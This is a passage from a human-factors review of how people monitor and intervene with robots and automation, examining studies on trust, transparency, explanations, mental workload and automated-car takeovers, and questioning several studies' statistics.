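For their main result, Zahedi and Sreedharan added the cost of the robot's plans to the minutes people spent monitoring it. This total averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always-explicable one. They report a t value of 9.63, which looks too large. With groups of 18 and 10 people, the stated means and standard deviations give a t of about 2.4 or 3.2, depending on the version of the test. Treating all 280 rounds as independent would give about 10. The smaller values would still be significant on the one-sided test they used, but the evidence would be much weaker.

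The standard deviation for the always-explicable group, 4,045, is also suspicious. The most expensive plan costs 500 and a round of monitoring adds about 3, so ten rounds can cost at most about 5,030. Ten totals between zero and that limit cannot have a standard deviation above about 2,650. The mistake may therefore be in the standard deviation rather than the test.

Nearly all of the reduction in cost came from the robot's plans. Ten rounds of monitoring accounted for only about 30, while the groups' costs differed by about 3,000. In the task that people reached at the highest level of trust, the explicable plan had a cost of 500, compared with 19 for the lower-cost plan. In the other three tasks, the explicable plan's cost was 1.3 to 2.1 times that of the lower-cost plan. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the cost the designers assigned to clearing rubble.

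The estimated monitoring rates even suggest that people would monitor the trust-aware robot more often than an always-explicable one. Under the model, trust in an always-explicable robot rises to the highest level and stays there, so people monitor it in 23% of rounds. Trust in the trust-aware robot keeps falling when someone catches it following a surprising plan. In the long run, it would spend about 15% of rounds at trust level 2, 28% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. People would monitor it in about 37% of rounds, and in 28% of all rounds they would be watching a surprising plan that they might well stop.

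In this model, acting as people expect reduces both monitoring and intervention but makes the robot take longer routes. An explanation might reduce this disadvantage. If one sentence about the rubble had persuaded people to accept the long way round, the robot could have followed the plan with a cost of 19 without losing their trust.

### Trust after a failure

More recently, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied people who supervised a mobile robot arm that could fail while they also tracked a target on a screen. Their model suggests that people are more likely to interrupt the robot during difficult tasks when they have little trust in it and are less engaged. The robot could also ask for help instead of waiting to be interrupted. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot that considered trust when deciding whether to ask for help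 performed better than one that didn't, and people trusted it more afterwards.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people gave higher trust ratings after a planning failure when the robot showed full or partial awareness of the failure than when it showed none (p < 0.001 for both). Trust ratings did not differ significantly between full and partial awareness (p = 0.49). Higher trust ratings don't establish that people watch such a robot less, though a supervisor might reasonably do so because the robot may report its own errors.

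*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust relates to whether people let a robot work alone. Sixteen people in a simulated hospital each made 60 medicine deliveries, choosing each time whether to send the robot alone or steer it themselves. Between deliveries, they counted coloured shapes, a stand-in for sorting medicines. The researchers' model assumed that each person was in a state of either high or low trust. In the high state, people sent the robot alone every time for deliveries to one room and 91% of the time for deliveries to several, compared with 51% and 46% in the low state. The model inferred these states from people's choices, so some of the gap comes from how it defines the states, although the researchers report that the states matched people's own trust ratings.

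After each failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake. People with high trust were most likely to keep it after a denial (88%) and least likely after an apology (67%). Only the long explanation and the apology restored trust when it was low, with estimated probabilities of 10% and 4%. Each message followed at most about 60 failures, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

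Restoring trust would not have improved these people's scores. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, and a failed one lost 100. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it alone earned an average of 12.5 points, while steering it always earned 30. It would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it alone to match steering. On points alone, people with low trust made the better choice more often because they steered more, and an explanation that restored their trust would have led them to steer less.

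## Does transparency add to mental workload or reduce it?

Understanding a machine's explanation takes effort, but so does guessing what the machine is doing without one. Most experiments that compare the two simulate control rooms, military missions or ship navigation, and the machine is often software that gives advice or runs equipment. The displays usually combine transparency with explanation.

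### The evidence up to 2021

In a 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021 for experiments that compared more and less transparent machines in safety-critical work. They kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Two of the 17 found that transparency raised workload, and the others that reported workload results found no change or a reduction.

Neither increase clearly reflects harder thinking. In one study, people watched a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers, and their eyes rested on the display for longer when it contained more symbols. This may have been because they were thinking harder or just because they had more to look at. Another study in the review used the same measure and found no significant change. In the second study with an increase, by Guznov and colleagues (2020), people supervised a robot and put it back on course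 when it strayed. Their NASA-TLX scores rose, but mainly on the physical demand scale. The researchers suspected that people had counted the extra reading as physical work.

The review sorts the studies by what people had to do.

| Person's role | Studies | Effect of transparency on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the machine's proposals | 6 | No change wherever researchers measured it |
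| Supervise the machine and step in | 5 | Mostly lower; higher in one study |
| Only monitor the machine | 6 | One increase, one reduction, otherwise no change |

Someone who has to accept or reject a robot's plan needs to check it anyway, so a display of the robot's reasoning can save them from searching for the same facts. A supervisor who may have to step in can save effort in the same way. For someone who only watches and has no decision to make, the extra information may just be more to read.

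However, the studies differ in more than the person's role. Only one monitoring study found a reduction in workload. It used a flight simulation with an automated wingman, an aircraft that flies alongside the pilot's own. Pilots reported less workload when the wingman announced that it would support them and correct their errors. The promise of help may have reduced their workload more than knowing the wingman's plans did.

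The 17 studies had between 10 and 176 participants. Twelve tested people with no expertise in the task, typically students, and four tested experts. Novices may need a display to show them what experienced operators can tell at a glance, so experts might save less effort and still have to look through the information.

### More information, less work

In one of the best-known experiments in the review, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people defend a base with uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles by choosing the best of the plans a software agent proposed. Fuller displays gave the agent's reasoning and projections through text boxes, bullet points, a cog-shaped graphic, colours and icons of varying opacity. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, people with these displays accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Workload did not change significantly on either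 NASA-TLX or eye-tracking measures.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that the form of the information can matter more than the amount. They had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them, and conditions such as traffic changed these figures. One group worked from a map and a list of alerts. A second also saw bar charts of the software's final scores for each vehicle. The third saw the same charts, with a symbol and a number marking each adjustment the software had made.

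| Extra information | Average NASA-TLX score | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 14.2 seconds |
| Final scores | 59.3 | 19.9 seconds |
| Final scores and adjustments | 52.9 | 15.7 seconds |

The fullest display was significantly less demanding than the one with only the final scores (p = 0.02), although it showed everything that display did and more. The likely reason is that people had to check the software's sums, which were sometimes wrong. Suppose bad weather adds 14 minutes to a journey but the software adds only 10. If the screen shows just the total, a person has to find the weather symbol on the map and redo the calculation. If the chart shows the 10 next to a weather symbol, the person only has to compare it with 14.

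The comparison with the first group is less clear. After each mission, the two groups with charts had to judge whether the software's information was accurate, while the first group waited through a three-second countdown. Some of the additional workload may have come from making that judgement instead of from the display. The two groups with charts did the same tasks, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them.

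Every participant did half the missions with a recommendation from the software and half without one. With a recommendation, people who had extra information chose the right vehicle more often than people without it (p = 0.01), and their workload was not significantly higher (p = 0.27). Without a recommendation, the extra information raised workload (p = 0.02) but did not significantly improve their choices.

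*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), an earlier experiment from the same group, also compared showing final scores alone with showing final scores plus adjustments. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people an adviser that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. The fuller display again reduced workload and helped people decide faster and more accurately. With final scores alone, people rejected good advice more often when the adviser was less reliable, and the fuller display eliminated this difference. But it did not reduce how often people accepted bad advice from the more reliable adviser. If a robot had been carrying out these plans, the fuller display would have prevented unneeded interventions but would not have led people to intervene more often when they should.

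*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), another study of uncrewed vehicles, found that greater transparency lowered workload and helped people distinguish good advice from bad. These three experiments are strong evidence that a well-designed chart can save effort in this kind of task. They are weaker evidence about a moving robot, which may act before someone has time to study a chart.

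Loft and colleagues' *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, first published in 2021, examined how often people checked an adviser's work. With more transparency, people checked less and decided faster. When a mission carried a high risk, they checked more, reported more workload and were better at rejecting wrong advice. The extra effort was probably worthwhile. A display that made people relax about risky missions could have lowered their workload but made their decisions worse.

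### On the main display or beside it

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The first two dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. In the second experiment, crews also heard spoken information about what the automation was doing. Operators rated their tasks as less complex, responded faster when something went wrong and noticed more abnormal readings.

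In the third experiment, the automation ran start-up procedures for the whole plant. Additional screens showed the current step, alerts, and the automation's past and upcoming actions. The screens did not significantly change workload, but with them operators noticed fewer abnormal readings and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

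That explanation fits the robot-eyes experiments, in which people looked less at the arm and more at the screen, but it is only one possibility. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the display, and Skraaning and Jamieson attribute the difference to the kind of automation. The first two experiments also included some dedicated screens for controllers and automatic programs, so separate screens cannot always be harmful. A direct test would compare showing the same facts about the same automation on the main display and beside it.

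The first two experiments measured workload with a scale of perceived task complexity. An operator might find a task less complex and still have to concentrate just as hard, so the improvement may not mean a lower score for mental demand.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that a system that steers ships should show information where the navigator already needs to look. It could draw boxes around the vessels it has detected, mark those that pose a collision risk and highlight its chosen route.

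### Effort, time and pressure

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested displays for a ship that avoids collisions by itself. Thirty-four professional navigators interpreted what the system was doing in 16 traffic situations. The displays had four levels of transparency, each showing a different combination of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

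More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without significantly raising their workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and planned to do. In heavy traffic, the additional information kept their understanding of the system's reasoning from declining, but their workload still rose.

Transparency may therefore make people slower without making the task feel more demanding. On workload questionnaires, people usually rate how demanding a task was, so someone who works at the same intensity for longer can give the same rating. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the group that saw only the final scores took 5.7 seconds longer per correct decision than the group without extra information. Over 120 missions, a delay of that size adds up to about 11 minutes. The group with the fullest display took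 1.5 seconds longer per correct decision, which adds up to about three minutes.

People in that experiment had up to a minute for each decision and on average used at most about a third of it. A worker beside a robot arm might have one second to decide whether to stop it, and would have to skip part of the explanation, read faster or neglect something else. Van de Merwe and colleagues urge caution about using such displays in time-critical work because the navigators' comprehension was slower.

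One way to avoid the delay is to explain the machine before work begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told 72 students in advance which factors a ship-steering adviser considered. The students followed its advice more often than people in an earlier experiment and kept their ships further from collision. However, the researchers had also changed the adviser to account for the rules for passing other ships, so the explanation may not be the only cause of the improvement. In a second experiment, they displayed the adviser's confidence next to each recommendation and found no benefit. They were mainly interested in whether people followed and trusted the advice, so these results do not show whether explaining a system in advance reduces workload.

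Another option is to let people choose how much information they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but were no more accurate when they could choose the level than when it was fixed. Choosing might still suit people whose needs change during a shift, but it gives them one more decision to make, and someone who wrongly believes the machine is working well has little reason to ask for details.

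### A warning from the cockpit, with a contradiction

The clearest claim that transparency adds to workload comes from a US Army report dated November 2025, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. In their experiment, 24 qualified military aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours, did four jobs at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, changing radio settings, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. When a model estimated that they had too much to do, automation could take over one of the jobs.

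Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions. In the transparent conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, and let the aviators adjust some of the automation's decision rules. In the opaque conditions, they saw only a set of switches. Handoffs were either voluntary, where the system suggested a change and the aviator decided, or forced, where the system took over or returned a job by itself.

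The researchers report that the panel significantly increased workload (p = 0.002), although they had expected it to do the opposite. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for demanding flights. The reported increase is in a composite of ten measures, of which only two changed significantly with transparency, how efficiently the aviators multitasked and their score on the warning lights. The aviators' own ratings of workload hardly differed between the displays.

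The table shows these two measures and the two sets of ratings. The researchers reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. Here, the scores have their original direction, so higher is better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
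| Workload rating during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |

On these figures, the aviators handled their jobs better with the transparent display, which is the opposite of what the report concludes. Their pupils also widened less, by about 6% over their resting size compared with 9% for the opaque display, but the difference was not significant. The figures also contradict the report's conclusion about one part of situation awareness, anticipating what would happen next. The report concludes that this was better with opaque displays, but the average scores were 0.21 and 0.36 with the opaque displays and 0.72 and 0.54 with the transparent ones.

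Either the published averages have the wrong signs or the researchers misread the reversed scores when they interpreted the composite. The main test can't show which. It started with seven statistical components that summarised the ten measures. A joint test of seven components in 24 people would normally have 7 and 17 degrees of freedom, but the report gives 1 and 23, which suggests that the researchers merged the components into a single score. The direction of such components is arbitrary, so a merged score can show that two displays differed but not which was more demanding.

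The experiment is weak evidence that transparency raises workload, but it does show how much the answer can depend on the measure. In the questionnaire results alone, the panel appears to make almost no difference.

The type of handoff did not significantly change overall workload either (p = 0.205), but it may have affected monitoring. While the fuel job was automated, aviators spent 18% to 33% of their looking time on it after forced handoffs and 12% to 14% after voluntary ones (p = 0.049). Aviators could not take the job back after a forced handoff, so the extra watching could not lead to an intervention.

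### Why two meta-analyses disagree

In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) averaged the effects from many experiments and found that transparency clearly improved performance. Pharmer and colleagues describe the improvement as large for accuracy and medium for speed. People also relied more on the automation and had better situation awareness.

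Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was much more sceptical, finding little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a principle everywhere. The two analyses included different experiments and combined them differently. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues included 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and combined only those that made the same kind of comparison. For example, they kept experiments that added one type of information separate from those that added several.

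After this sorting, one of the main comparisons contained just ten studies. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that these ten do not establish an average improvement in performance for studies of that kind. There may be no effect, or it may vary too much for ten studies to estimate. Combining a broader range of studies makes an average benefit easier to detect, but that average may not describe any particular display. For example, experiments that replaced a blank screen with a full set of graphs and reasons are little help to someone who wants to add a single status line to a robot.

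The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret because people relied more on the automation, which can raise accuracy by itself. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two plans 90% of the time. If people follow it in 80% of cases, chosen at random, they will be right 74% of the time. If they follow it in 95% of cases, still chosen at random, they will be right 86% of the time, though they are no better at spotting its errors.

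Neither analysis settles whether transparency adds to mental workload or reduces it. By October 2023, Rajabiyazdi had identified 24 experiments that measured workload but had not yet combined their results. Sargent and colleagues' analysis also covered workload, but later researchers cite it mainly for its findings on accuracy, speed and reliance.

### Finding no difference and ruling out a cost

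Many of these experiments report that transparency did not significantly change workload, but small experiments can miss a modest increase in workload. One review counts such results, but counting them does not make a modest increase easier to detect.

Suppose a display raises NASA-TLX scores by four points, and each experiment compares two groups of 20 people. If scores vary about as much as they did in Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, each experiment has only about a 14% chance of finding a significant increase. The chance that six such experiments all fail to find one is about 40%, and a reviewer would then count six findings of no effect.

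Rajabiyazdi describes a small experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning program to help them judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. The program showed which measurements had most influenced its conclusion, the rules it had followed, or both. The researchers found no evidence that these explanations improved workload, trust, reliance or performance, but the result does not rule out a modest benefit.

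When Gegoff and colleagues combined the two groups that received extra information, the average workload score was 4.8 points higher than without it. They treated this as no difference because the p-value was 0.05. Plausible values for the difference range from about zero to about ten points, so a considerable increase is possible.

The navigator experiment is more reassuring. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that heavy traffic raised workload, so their measure was evidently sensitive enough to detect a change in demand. This makes it less likely that transparency imposed a burden of similar size, though the measure could have missed a smaller one.

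To rule out a meaningful increase in workload from transparency, researchers have to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then show that all the plausible values fall below that limit. If the limit were five NASA-TLX points and transparency had no real effect, a study comparing two separate groups would need about 97 people in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase. Gegoff and colleagues had at most 48 in each group. Testing the same people on both displays would require fewer participants, provided that using one display did not change how they used the other.

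## Should a robot say only what it is doing, or also why?

The displays in most workload experiments mix status information with reasons. The two are easier to separate in messages. An experimenter can have a robot announce "I'm going to the kitchen" and include or leave out "because nobody has searched it yet" without changing anything else about the robot.

### A rescue robot with four ways of communicating

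*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) reports an online experiment on this question with 72 people. Each participant worked with a virtual robot, RescueBot, on a simple map of nine areas. Each team had ten minutes to find eight injured people and animals among 20 healthy ones and carry the injured to a drop zone in a set order.

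The robot behaved the same way for everyone but communicated in one of four styles. In the silent style, it sent messages only when it needed help. In the status style, it reported its actions, findings and decisions. In the explaining style, it added reasons to these reports. In the adaptive style, it gave most reasons only once and, in the last five minutes, sent only the most important messages.

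Everyone did the task at two levels of mutual dependence. At the low level, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and their own drop zone. At the high level, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it had to ask for help.

| Style | Trust (average rank) | Reliance (average rank) | NASA-TLX score, low / high dependence | Correct answers about the robot, low / high dependence |
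|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 33 | 56 | 39.4 / 44.6 | 18% / 56% |
| Status | 85 | 70 | 34.6 / 39.2 | 42% / 59% |
| Explaining | 84 | 78 | 30.2 / 37.2 | 47% / 71% |
| Adaptive | 88 | 86 | 33.9 / 36.7 | 44% / 69% |

The ranks run from 1 to 144, because each of the 72 people did the task twice. Reliance is the share of victims that the participant found first but left for the robot to rescue.

People trusted the robot far more when it communicated (p < 0.0001 for each style compared with silence), and they also felt they understood it better. Adding reasons to the status reports made no significant difference to either. RescueBot never failed at anything it attempted, so the experiment can't show whether messages help people tell a reliable robot from an unreliable one. The RescueBot experiment is part of Verhagen's doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*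 (2026), which also reports early evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with an agent.

Communication did not significantly change workload. People working with the silent robot reported the highest average workload in both tasks, so there is no sign that messages were a burden. But with only 18 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest increase in workload from adding reasons. Averaged over both tasks, workload scores were 3.2 points lower with the explaining style than with the status style. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a plausible range from 12 points lower to 6 points higher. The analysis used the average of the six NASA-TLX scales, so it doesn't isolate mental demand.

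The effect on situation awareness was clearer. When dependence was low, people with the silent robot answered 18% of the questions about it correctly. All but one of the questions had five possible answers, so guessing would have produced about the same score. With each of the other styles, people got more than twice as many right.

When dependence was high, only the explaining style led to significantly better answers than silence. The adaptive group scored just two percentage points lower than the explaining group, so this result doesn't show that people needed constant reasons. The silent group scored 56%, much better than before. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a robot they depend on. But the questions had also changed. Two of the eight now asked which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and even the silent robot revealed this when it asked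 for help. Answering both correctly instead of guessing would add at most 20 percentage points, about half of the increase.

### Did the reasons increase reliance?

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on a robot that explains itself. People left significantly more victims to the explaining robot than to the silent one, but not significantly more than to the one that only reported its status. They relied significantly more on the adaptive robot than on either the silent or the status-only robot. Because the study compares six pairs of styles, a standard correction for multiple tests would leave only the difference between the adaptive and silent styles significant.

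Some of what the study counted as a reason was information about the robot's next action. When RescueBot set off to collect a victim, the status version named only the area it was heading for. The explaining and adaptive versions also named the victim it was going to pick up, and the adaptive version kept this detail every time. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that this message increased reliance, because people who knew which victim the robot was after could leave that victim to it. But naming the victim is transparency rather than explanation, so people may have needed to know more about what the robot was about to do, rather than why.

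Some of the other reasons gave people very little information. RescueBot explained that it was picking up a victim because the victim had to go to the drop zone, which was the goal of the task. Its statement that it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults was more useful, since people could learn from it which jobs they would always have to do. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not have added enough information to produce large differences between the communicating styles.

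Giving reasons may have affected how people and the robot divided the work. People with the silent or status robot rescued a significantly larger share of the victims themselves when dependence was high than when it was low. With the explaining and adaptive robots, the increase was smaller and not significant. The researchers think explanations helped with coordination. However, the robot's style did not significantly change people's share of the rescues at either level of dependence. The explaining robot's partners also already tended to do more of the rescuing when dependence was low, which left less room for an increase.

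People pressed buttons to report where they were searching and whom they had found. They sent more of these messages when dependence was high with all three communicating styles, but not with the silent robot. A robot that communicates may therefore prompt its partner to communicate more when the task calls for it, which is work that a count of interventions would not include.

The extra messages may have been worth sending, because teams tended to do better when people sent more messages, knew more about what the robot was doing and reported less workload. These are only correlations, however, and the robot's style had no significant effect on the team's performance.

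### When the robot leaves the planned route

A robot's reasons should matter more when it does something unexpected. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 82 people. They followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, counting red and blue barrels that stood for possible bombs along the way.

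Participants had watched a video of the planned route and completed a training mission in which the robot followed that route and crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, the robot left the route before the river came into view. It did so silently for half the participants, while the others, who had heard it announce each stage of both missions, were given a reason: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up."

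Trust fell when the robot turned without speaking and held steady when it explained the turn. Just after the turn, the two groups' trust ratings differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001). The robot's voice alone probably doesn't explain this gap, since its announcements made no significant difference to trust during training. But no group heard the robot announce the turn without giving the reason. Hearing only "right turn" might have reassured people that the robot knew where it was going, or alarmed them.

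At the end, half of the participants in each group learned that the shortcut had worked. The others learned that the mission had failed because the riverbed had not fully dried and quicksand blocked the way. If the robot had given them an explanation, it was wrong, but it had protected their trust until then because they could not check it. The bad news lowered trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, and across both outcomes trust was 0.8 points higher when it had.

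Participants had to stay close to the robot, so they could not stop it or choose another route. If they could have, the explanation might have kept some of them from interrupting a good shortcut and led others into the quicksand. That would have lowered both f and h in the intervention-rate formula. Steady trust therefore does not show that trust is well calibrated.

Neither the six NASA-TLX scales nor the accuracy of the barrel counts differed significantly between the silent and explaining robots. This is reassuring about a single explanation, which would take about five seconds to say at an ordinary pace, but it is little evidence about a robot that explains itself all day. People rated the whole mission, so a few seconds of extra effort would hardly have changed their ratings. The barrel counts were also an imprecise measure, since people's scores in the training mission barely predicted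 their scores in the main one (r = 0.23). Their workload ratings were much more consistent (r = 0.71).

### Reasons that only add reading

An explanation can take effort to follow without telling people anything new. In *Robot Transparency and Team Orientation Effects on Human–Robot Teaming*, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) varied how much information a ground robot included in its text messages to the person supervising it, and found that greater transparency had both benefits and limitations. They also tested messages that used "we" to present the robot as a member of the team, but this wording was ineffective and may have done harm.

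The experiment appears to be one covered in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, because the ground robot, the text messages and the supervisor's role all match. In that experiment, people put a straying robot back on course. They reported more workload with fuller messages, and the fuller messages did not improve their situation awareness.

The wording of the messages suggests why. Even the shorter messages gave a reason, since the robot said there was an obstacle on the right and that it was therefore turning left. The longer messages added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Most people could have guessed that, so the addition gave them more to read but almost no new information. Because both versions gave a reason, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the robot reported only its turns.

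Of these message experiments, this one comes closest to measuring whether people stepped in at the right moments. Fuller messages did not change the number of correct responses or correct rejections. If those terms have their usual signal detection meanings, people caught no more of the robot's errors and were no more likely to leave it alone when it was on course. Other kinds of message may do better. Bogg and Birrell (2026) report in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions in an automated vehicle.

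### Answering the question a person actually has

RescueBot and the military robot gave reasons without being asked. Someone who sees a delivery robot take the long corridor may want to know why it didn't take the short one. A contrastive explanation answers that kind of question by giving the reason for choosing one option over another. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* distinguishes this from stating how confident the machine is and from listing the observations that led to its decision, and treats all three as ways to help people judge when to take control.

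Verhagen and colleagues left contrastive explanations out of their experiment partly because including them would have made the messages considerably longer. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, however, Winikoff (2026) found in a computational evaluation that contrastive questions make explanations significantly shorter. These agents choose actions based on their beliefs, desires and intentions, and a full answer to "Why did you do that?" may have to go through many of them. If the person asks why the agent did one thing instead of another, the answer can leave out everything that applies equally to both. The delivery robot would need to mention only the rubble in the short corridor, not the parcel, its destination or the deadline.

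The two positions are compatible. RescueBot gave a brief reason with each message without being asked, so naming the option it had rejected would have taken extra words. When the person has already named that option, the robot can be briefer by explaining only how it differs from the robot's choice. Shorter answers take less time to read, but they aren't necessarily easier to understand.

The effort of processing an explanation also depends on what the person already knows. Packy (2025), in *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans*, reports three studies in which people judged computer-generated explanations of varying correctness before and after learning a complex sequence of steps. In two of the studies, they worked with a humanoid robot while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG and collected ratings of workload and trust. Packy concludes that learning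 gave people an internal model of the task, which reduced the mental effort of assessing an explanation's quality. Because the judgements made after learning always came second, practice at judging explanations may also have helped.

If Packy is right, experts can check a robot's reasons most easily, although they need them least. Novices have to work harder to check the reasons and may still miss a mistake. In the military mission, even an expert could not have checked the claim about the river, because the river was out of sight.

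Explanations also seem more useful when a situation is unclear. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI adviser, and more advanced explanations were particularly effective when the diagnosis was uncertain. This fits Kox and colleagues' finding that the robot's messages affected trust only after it deviated from the plan.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares how types of explanation affect workload, situation awareness, performance, trust and preference in a simulator where conditions keep changing. Measuring these outcomes together matters because people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them do the task.

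Language models could let people question a robot in their own words. Kox and colleagues expect that two-way conversation would help people understand a robot's decisions and forgive those that turn out badly. They cite a study in which robots with language models gained more trust. But more trust and forgiveness does not necessarily mean less effort. Someone who asks for reasons only when puzzled has fewer messages to process, but must notice that something needs explaining, ask about it and judge the answer. Forgiving a robot is also of doubtful value if the reason it gave was false.

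### When to explain, and how often

RescueBot's adaptive style offers some evidence that a robot doesn't need to keep repeating its reasons. The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, yet people trusted, understood and relied on it about as much as on the robot that always explained. They did not report significantly less workload, however. The adaptive robot also sent fewer messages near the end, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeating less from that of staying quiet under time pressure.

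Short explanations may be less effective than long ones at restoring trust after a robot fails. In the hospital delivery experiment, a long explanation occasionally restored lost trust, but a short one did not.

The evidence on when a robot should explain itself is mostly indirect. Kox and colleagues think the announcements during training had no effect because people had already seen the route on video. If so, a robot can give its partner less to listen to by showing the plan in advance and speaking only when it changes. Neither they nor Verhagen and colleagues compared the same explanation given before, during and after an action. Researchers have studied that question more in automated cars.

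Kox and colleagues endorse two ways to handle departures from the plan. The robot could ask permission first, or the team could agree beforehand when it may act on its own. Asking permission would have given participants a chance to object before the robot headed for the riverbed, but each request would interrupt them and require a decision, perhaps while they were counting barrels. With a prior agreement, the team would make those decisions before the mission, when they were less busy, but only for situations they had foreseen.

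Verhagen applies a similar idea in TEAMS, a robot system for firefighters. Steering a robot by camera is difficult when visibility is poor. TEAMS proposes intermediate destinations, explains them and drives to them by itself. The firefighter can think about where the robot should go next without steering it around every obstacle.

The thesis also studied agents in morally sensitive situations. People took on more moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences of a decision, and they preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. Suppose a robot explains that searching the next room would delay help for a victim it has already found. A firefighter who hears this may stop the robot and think hard about what to do, and both the interruption and the effort would be appropriate for such a decision.

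## Do drivers take over less often when an automated car explains itself?

When a self-driving car slows down on an open road, the driver may want to press the accelerator. A message such as "roadworks ahead" might be enough to stop them. Drivers also take over because the car prompts them to, but those takeovers don't show whether understanding the car changes how much they want to intervene.

### Requested and driver-chosen takeovers

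A driver's duties depend on the level of automation, which the standards body SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and intervene when necessary. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) argues that drivers are unlikely to know when to intervene, because much of what the car does is hidden from them. Under conditional automation (Level 3), drivers can watch a video until the car signals them to take over, which they must then do within a limited time.

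Most research is about takeovers that the car requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on them and cites an analysis in which drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond. An explanation may help drivers respond well, but the car has already determined when to ask. The explanation also may not help them understand the situation. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021), 225 people online saw a request either with extra information, in one of eight forms, or without it. People rated the information favourably, but it did not improve their situation awareness on objective measures.

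Drivers often choose to take over from automated cars. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites an estimate of one such takeover every four miles and links these takeovers to how much drivers trust the car. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), drivers' responses varied more when the takeover was optional than when it was mandatory.

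An explanation of the car's competence should reduce needless takeovers, which lowers f in the intervention-rate formula. For example, a driver has less reason to grab the wheel if the car shows that it has seen a cyclist and is about to brake. An explanation of the car's limits should increase needed takeovers, which raises h. A driver who learns that the car cannot recognise stationary objects, for instance, should take over when one blocks the lane.

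### Telling drivers what the car may miss

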